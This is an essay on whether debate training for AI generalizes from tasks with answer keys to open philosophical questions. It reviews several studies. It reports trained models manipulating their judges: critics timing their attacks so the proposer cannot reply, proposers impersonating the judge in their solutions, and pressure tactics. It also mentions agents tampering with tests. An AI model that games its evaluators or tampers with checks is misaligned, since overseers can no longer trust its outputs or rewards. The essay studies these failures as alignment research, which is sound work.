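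The critic also went from often agreeing with the proposer early in training to rarely agreeing by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Another critic trained on mathematics in 2026 learned to agree in its first turn and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A model with these habits would be a poor partner in a philosophical discussion, where people often make progress by granting a point.

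Pressing the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws can only persuade, since neither is evidence about decision theory. But it requires no knowledge of the subject, so it could transfer more easily than any other habit on this list. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic by the time training was 30 percent complete. Human judges might not be much safer, given the result announced in the title of Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026).

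### Models that take sides when they judge

Radharapu and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a debate about open questions. They took about 900 contested questions from ten datasets. The questions cover moral dilemmas, personal taste, social customs, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems, and stories or sentences that people interpret differently. Examples include whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends and whether parallel universes exist. Where a dataset recorded people's votes, the researchers generally dropped a question if more than 70 percent had chosen the same answer.

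They gave the questions to five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three roles:

- **Answer generator.** The model reasons about the question, then agrees, disagrees or calls it debatable.
- **Judge.** The model reads a short case for each side, written by another copy of itself. It either compares the two, with a tie allowed, or scores each from 0 to 10.
- **Debater.** Two models argue over several turns, and a third decides the outcome.

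The five models were fairly neutral when generating answers, but all of them were much more likely to take a side when judging or debating. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to give balanced answers does not carry over to the other roles. Here, transfer failed between roles within a single model, on the same questions.

The result is less damning than it first appears, because a judge may reasonably prefer one of two speeches while thinking the question open, as judges at school debating contests often do. The researchers found that their judges did pay attention to the quality of reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the speeches with a single word, such as "yes" or "no", the judges became extremely neutral. Neutrality also isn't always right. People disagree about whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, but that doesn't make both answers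 equally likely.

These objections matter less once the verdict becomes a reward, because training reinforces the winning conclusion whether the judge voted for the better speech or the truer view. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges of debates tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating. The same is true in the Newcomb illustration, where the proposer learns the judge's prior opinion. Even the answer generators' neutrality was partly due to the prompt, since GPT-4o often picked a side when the researchers asked for an open-ended response without offering a neutral option.

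### Learning from discussion without a winner

In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) tried to avoid the problem by removing the contest. Bailey's system, Dialectica, is for "wicked problems" such as pandemic planning or the design of a justice system, where any solution involves trade-offs and people can reasonably disagree. Several agents, each with a worldview such as an Indigenous rights activist's or a technology enthusiast's, discuss a list of topics over several rounds. No one scores them or tells them to win, persuade or agree. Bailey argues that this removes the incentive to bluff.

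The learning takes place in the text that introduces each agent to its task:

1. The agent makes a statement, using its description, its notes and any evidence it has looked up.
2. After each round, it writes a reflection on the exchange, including weaknesses in its own position.
3. At intervals, it proposes changes to its own description, such as its priorities or the kinds of evidence it prefers.
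4. A fixed set of rules rejects changes to protected parts, so that the agent keeps its identity.

In Bailey's notation, the new guidance is P(k+1) = P(k) ⊕ ΔP(k), where P(k) is the current guidance, ΔP(k) is the proposed change, and ⊕ means the rules limit the change before the system applies it. The model's weights stay the same.

Afterwards, Bailey asked all the agents the same questions and had their answers judged in pairs. Agents that had revised their own descriptions did consistently better than those that had not, across three tournaments and two models, Qwen3-30B and OpenAI's o4-mini. The Qwen agents improved most, and came close to or overtook an o4-mini agent that had not revised its description.

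So discussion can make a model's answers to open questions more appealing to a judge, even without an answer key or a winner. It is harder to say whether the answers are better supported. An agent that has spent many rounds collecting evidence and objections will probably sound better informed, and judges may reward that alone. Bailey did find more specific signs of learning in the records, where an agent would note in its reflections a weakness and then address it in its next statement, though an agent could do this well and still hold a mistaken view.

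Neither Bailey nor Radharapu and colleagues trained any model weights, so their results don't show how reinforcement learning would affect debaters or judges on open conceptual questions. Guan and Hou did train their agents, but on tasks with answer keys.

### The case for extending debate anyway

Kenton and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid tasks without answer keys, because nearly every task has a part that no program can check. For example, a coding agent should write code that others can maintain, and passing the tests doesn't guarantee this. People can't supply the rewards either when a single attempt may run to millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect today's models to judge the next ones during training, while people design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

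Their main aim is to reduce cheating, which is more modest than settling philosophical disputes. They worry that a model rewarded for cheating on many small tasks will learn that cheating is acceptable in general. Debate would help if a critic caught most of the cheating. A critic might be able to expose a coding agent that had tampered with its tests, even if the critic couldn't say anything useful about what makes code elegant. The case for debate is therefore stronger for fuzzy tasks that involve some checkable facts than for conceptual questions.

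Kenton and colleagues also warn that, with no objective truth to anchor the debate, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones. They consider hacking the judge the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. Their own word limits on critiques would hamper debates in philosophy, where Bob might need 150 words just to set out the chewing-gum case. In their preliminary experiments, allowing draws did no better than judge-only training and sometimes did worse, although a draw may be the most accurate verdict on a contested question.

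Some researchers want to use debate to train AI systems to do alignment research. They argue that these systems will help determine how later ones behave, so it is very important that their work is honest. The tasks would include interpreting results, designing experiments and working out what a theory implies. These are partly conceptual, but people can eventually check the result of an experiment or the steps of a derivation. This plan also relies on the judge to generalize far beyond the claims that people can assess.

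Irving is wary of relying on this kind of generalization. In an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026, Irving recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained mostly to answer factual questions. It had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it would readily write racist poems while still behaving well on factual questions. The anecdote is about an older model and does not involve debate, but it illustrates the worry here, that a model may behave well only on the type of task where it learned to.

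Irving hopes that a skilled opponent will expose a debater's unfair tricks. He told Reed how Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader of the US Senate, would watch members wander out of the chamber and call a vote when the numbers favored him. On Irving's account, Johnson got away with it because no equally skilled rival was there to expose the trick and get the rule changed. A well-designed training game would supply that rival. However, the analogy depends on everyone recognizing the trick as unfair once someone points it out. If a critic accuses Alice of begging the question about rationality, the judge may be unable to tell whether she has.

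In August 2026, Irving debated the prospects for alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety plans, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving can be more optimistic than Yudkowsky and still distrust generalization, because his new organization, Resolution, is looking for theoretical and experimental grounds for trusting a method before anyone relies on it. His optimism is therefore no reason to expect skill at debating checkable questions to carry over unaided to open conceptual ones.

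### Whether success on keyed tasks is necessary

Debate's success on questions with answer keys is not enough to show that it will succeed on open conceptual questions. In mathematics, correct solutions are often easier to defend, so an imperfect judge can still teach a proposer to be right. The Newcomb illustration shows how the same training could run just as smoothly on a question where neither position is easier to defend, or where the more popular position is easier to defend. One could still defend the existing experiments as a necessary first test, arguing that if debate can't improve answers in mathematics, it surely can't improve them in philosophy. On this view, success in mathematics justifies trying debate in philosophy.

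The first half is weaker than it looks, because debate can fail on tasks with answer keys for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. The judge may be too strong to need a critic, or the task may score only final answers, so that a critic's ability to find bad reasoning doesn't help. Neither failure is much evidence about how debate would work in philosophy. But if the critic wins by inventing quotations or bullying the judge, the failure should count heavily, because those methods work on any subject.

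A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that debate training would improve answers to open questions. If it would, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on a keyed task, and if it wouldn't, a 60 percent chance. After a success or a failure on the keyed task, the researcher's estimate becomes:

- after success = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39 percent
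- after failure = (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 10 percent

Here a failure is much more informative than a success. But if keyed tasks often fail for irrelevant reasons, so that the 90 percent drops to 70, a failure lowers the estimate only from 30 to about 24 percent, and a success raises it only to 33. Strict necessity would require the 90 percent to be 100, and no evidence supports that.

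Tasks that lie between mathematics and open philosophy would provide better evidence. Philosophers could write arguments and plant an invalid step in some of them, which would create an answer key for the flaws, though not for the conclusions. A critic trained on mathematics could look for the flaws, and a judge could decide whether the critic had found one. This would show whether the skill of finding faulty steps transfers to conceptual writing. Longer arguments with flaws that are hard to locate would also test for obfuscation.

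Researchers could assess whole essays too. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes a competition that the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organized to gauge how well AI does philosophy and to let other philosophers see for themselves. Autonomous agents with a human custodian may enter, and one agent had written an essay of about 2,300 words. A similar exercise could test transfer. Philosophers would make blind comparisons between essays by a debate-trained model and essays by a model trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. To reduce the risk of rewarding persuasiveness alone, they could list the errors in each essay before choosing, and some of them could start out holding the opposite view.
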